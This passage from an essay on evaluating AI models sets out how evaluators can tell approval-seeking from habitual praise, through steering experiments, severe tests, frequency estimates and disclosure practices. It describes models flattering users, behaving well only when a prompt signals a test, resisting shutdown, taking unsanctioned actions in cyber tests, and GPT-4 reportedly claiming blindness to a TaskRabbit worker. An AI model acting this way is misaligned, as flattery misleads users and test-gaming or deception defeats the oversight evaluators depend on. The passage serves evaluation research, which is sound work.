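The proud user's request distinguishes accuracy from the other two explanations, but only the request about the rival's calculation distinguishes approval-seeking from a habit of praising. If an approval-seeking model would report a nonexistent mistake in 60% of requests about a rival's calculation, and a model with a habit of praising would do so in 5%, each false report multiplies the odds of approval-seeking over the habit by 12. Each answer without a false report multiplies those odds by about 0.42 (0.40/0.95).

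It also helps to repeat the test with a harmless story. Summerfield and colleagues point out that researchers often give a model two conflicting goals in a menacing setting, such as finishing a task and letting itself be shut down. If the model wavers, they may report that it resists shutdown. But a model might waver in the same way if it were instructed to recommend one dessert and then told that another was better. In that case, the wavering would be stronger evidence of how it handles contradictory instructions than of a wish to survive.

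The evaluator can then intervene on the representation as follows:

1. Find a direction in the new version's activations that stands for the user's likely displeasure, by comparing requests whose authors would resent a correction with requests whose authors would welcome one.
2. Add this direction to the activations while the model answers a neutral request, and check whether it corrects mistakes less often.
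3. Subtract the direction while the model answers a proud author, and check whether it corrects them more often.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with random directions of the same length, because any strong enough push can disrupt an answer.

If the behaviour follows the relevant direction and not the random ones, the representation probably influences the behaviour. This is evidence against a habit of praising everything, which shouldn't depend on how the user will react. It doesn't prove that the model seeks approval, since a model trained to be gentle with sensitive people might use the same representation. If the behaviour doesn't follow the relevant direction, the evaluator may have chosen the wrong layer, or the model may represent the user's displeasure without using it for this decision.

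### Internal differences and behaviour

Two models can have conflicting representations and still behave identically. Suppose that a layer has two units, which respond to three requests as follows:

| Request | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| P | (3, 1) | (3, 10) |
| Q | (4, 1) | (4, 10) |
| R | (3, 1.5) | (3, 15) |

The only change is that the second unit's activations are ten times as large in the new version. P is closer to R (a distance of 0.5) than to Q (1) in the old version, but closer to Q (1) than to R (5) in the new one. A search for representational conflicts could therefore select these requests. But if the new version's next layer gives the second unit one-tenth of its former weight, the two versions give the same answer to every input.

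In a less artificial example from neuroscience, *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* (2026) examines a network that predicts the responses of neurons in the mouse visual system reasonably well. The paper calls the network only a "partial digital twin" because it processes stimuli differently from the mouse.

Conversely, two models' representations can match perfectly at one layer while their answers conflict, because later layers use those representations differently. For example, both models may give a request a risk score of 0.6 at that layer, but one refuses requests that score above 0.5 and the other refuses only those above 0.7.

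### Known training objectives and unknown internal ones

In the face study, Guo and colleagues had an easier problem than a safety evaluator does, because they knew each network's training objective and could check their analysis against it. A safety evaluator wants to identify an internal objective that nobody chose or wrote down, and that may not be among the evaluator's candidates.

Knowing a model's training objective isn't enough to determine what objective it learned. The CoinRun agent earned reward only for reaching the coin, but it learned to run to the end of the level. Conversely, two models with different training objectives might learn nearly the same objective.

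This also affects the calculation for the 20 pairs, because retrained copies may have different internal objectives despite sharing a training objective. If a recipe produces an accuracy-seeking model from some random starts and an approval-seeking model from others, the copies will often disagree because their aims differ, which is what the evaluator wants to detect. An evaluator using the 30% baseline would then treat that difference as noise. If some copies disagree unusually often, the evaluator should study them individually before averaging the results.

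Behaviour during a test can't by itself establish a model's objective. In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) fine-tuned a small Llama model to comply with its instructions when a prompt explicitly signalled an evaluation. The model behaved differently when a prompt conveyed the same intent only implicitly. He notes that a model might depend on such signals either because it has learned a fragile association with the wording of tests or because it behaves well in tests to pursue something else. Both produce the same behaviour within the evaluation, so he concludes that evaluators also need structural or internal evidence. That evidence has to include interventions because, as the example of the rescaled unit shows, a difference in representations may have no effect on behaviour.

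### Severe tests

Data that agree with a claim are poor evidence for it if the method used was practically incapable of finding flaws in the claim. The philosopher Deborah Mayo describes this as a minimal requirement for testing in Error Statistics' *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)*.

The 16 disagreements are a fairly severe test of whether the versions differ by more than retraining noise, but not of whether the new version seeks approval, because a habit of praise could have produced them just as easily. The request about a rival's correct calculation is a much better test of approval-seeking, since a model that seeks approval and one that praises out of habit should answer it differently.

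Mayo was commenting on work by the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues, who argue in *On the importance of severely testing deep learning models of cognition* (2023) that claims of similarity between networks and people often rest on weak tests. In one experiment she describes, people and networks both seemed to learn categories that depended on how an object's parts were arranged. When the experimenters kept the parts but changed the arrangement, people changed their answers, but the networks didn't, because they had relied on the parts alone.

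In a comment on Mayo's post, Bowers gives the more recent example of Centaur, a model of human cognition that predicted people's behaviour better than specialised cognitive models in 159 of 160 experiments. Bowers and colleagues then changed the materials in a memory task and found that Centaur could often recall 256 digits, while people recall about seven.

Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis*, replied to a critique by Bowers and colleagues. They accept that no current model explains all the data on human vision. But they argue that the failure of particular networks can't refute neural networks in general, because a network can implement any potential computational mechanism. Failures can instead lead to better models. For example, after researchers found that image classifiers relied heavily on texture, they developed training methods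 that made networks rely more on larger shapes. Golan, Taylor and colleagues recommend comparing many models and reporting both their failures and their relative successes, and they call controversial stimuli a powerful way to do so. *Dynamic causal modelling revisited*, which concerns models of brain activity, goes further, arguing that researchers can only infer that one model is better than another.

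The same reasoning applies to hypotheses about a model's objective. Suppose that approval correctly predicts 75% of the new version's answers to new kinds of request, praise predicts 60% and accuracy 55%. All three make errors, but approval is the best guide to what the model will do next. That gives the evaluator a good reason to test the model where flattery could be dangerous, such as in medical advice. If the best hypothesis predicted only 56%, its narrow lead would be of little use. The two positions are compatible as long as the comparison uses inputs on which each hypothesis can fail. Even then, finding that one hypothesis predicts better than the others can't show that a model is safe.

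### Existence and frequency

An optimised pair proves that the models differ, but doesn't show how often they would differ in use. A search might find the same 20 pairs whether the models conflict on one request in ten or one in ten billion, because it targets conflicts however rare they are. Statisticians can correct for a biased sample if they know each item's probability of being included, but an optimiser doesn't provide those probabilities. The pairs are also artificial, since a user normally sends one request and never sees how the model would have treated the other request in the pair.

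To estimate how often a behaviour occurs, the evaluator has to define it and count it in a random sample of real requests. If the new version flatters someone instead of correcting their mistake in 12 of 10,000 random conversations, the estimated rate is 0.12%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.06% to 0.21%.

Even a rate from repeated tests applies only to the conditions of those tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of AISI's 43 runs, or 21%. AISI had enabled internet access, and the cybersecurity safeguards Anthropic uses for its generally released models were off. The rate therefore doesn't show how often the model would take such actions for ordinary customers, but the nine runs disprove any claim that the model never takes them.

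Summerfield and colleagues compare research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. When a chimpanzee called Washoe first saw a swan, she reportedly signed "water bird", and researchers took this as evidence that she could combine words creatively. They had not worked out how often apt combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded and counted the signs of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had unknowingly prompted him.

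### What a report should disclose

Readers can judge a set of controversial pairs only if they know how the evaluator obtained it. A report should therefore include:

- the number of searches, including those that failed, and their settings;
- the number of pairs found and discarded, with the reasons and whether the evaluator chose them before seeing the results;
- the models that guided the search and the ones that supplied the final count;
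- the results of every control, including the range of disagreement among retrained copies;
- the predictions written down in advance, and any explanation added later;
- the conditions of the test, such as the model's tools, instructions and safeguards;
- the frequency of the behaviour in ordinary use, or a statement that nobody has measured it.

The conditions of a test can change what its result means. According to a widely repeated story, GPT-4 tried to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and claimed to be blind. Summerfield and colleagues note that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and had done the web browsing for the model.

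Discarded pairs can change the statistics just as much. Suppose the evaluator had started with 40 pairs, found that the new copies disagreed on 16, and dropped 20 of the 24 pairs on which they agreed. The published result would still be 16 of 20. But with a noise rate of 30%, 16 or more disagreements would occur by chance about 12% of the time in 40 pairs, compared with 6 times in a million in 20 pairs.

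The number of analyses matters too. An evaluator who tries 40 independent measures, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, has an 87% chance of at least one false alarm. Readers can allow for this if they know how many measures the evaluator tried. A result that had a 6-in-a-million probability of arising by chance would remain convincing after 1,000 attempts, because the chance of at least one such result would still be below 1%.
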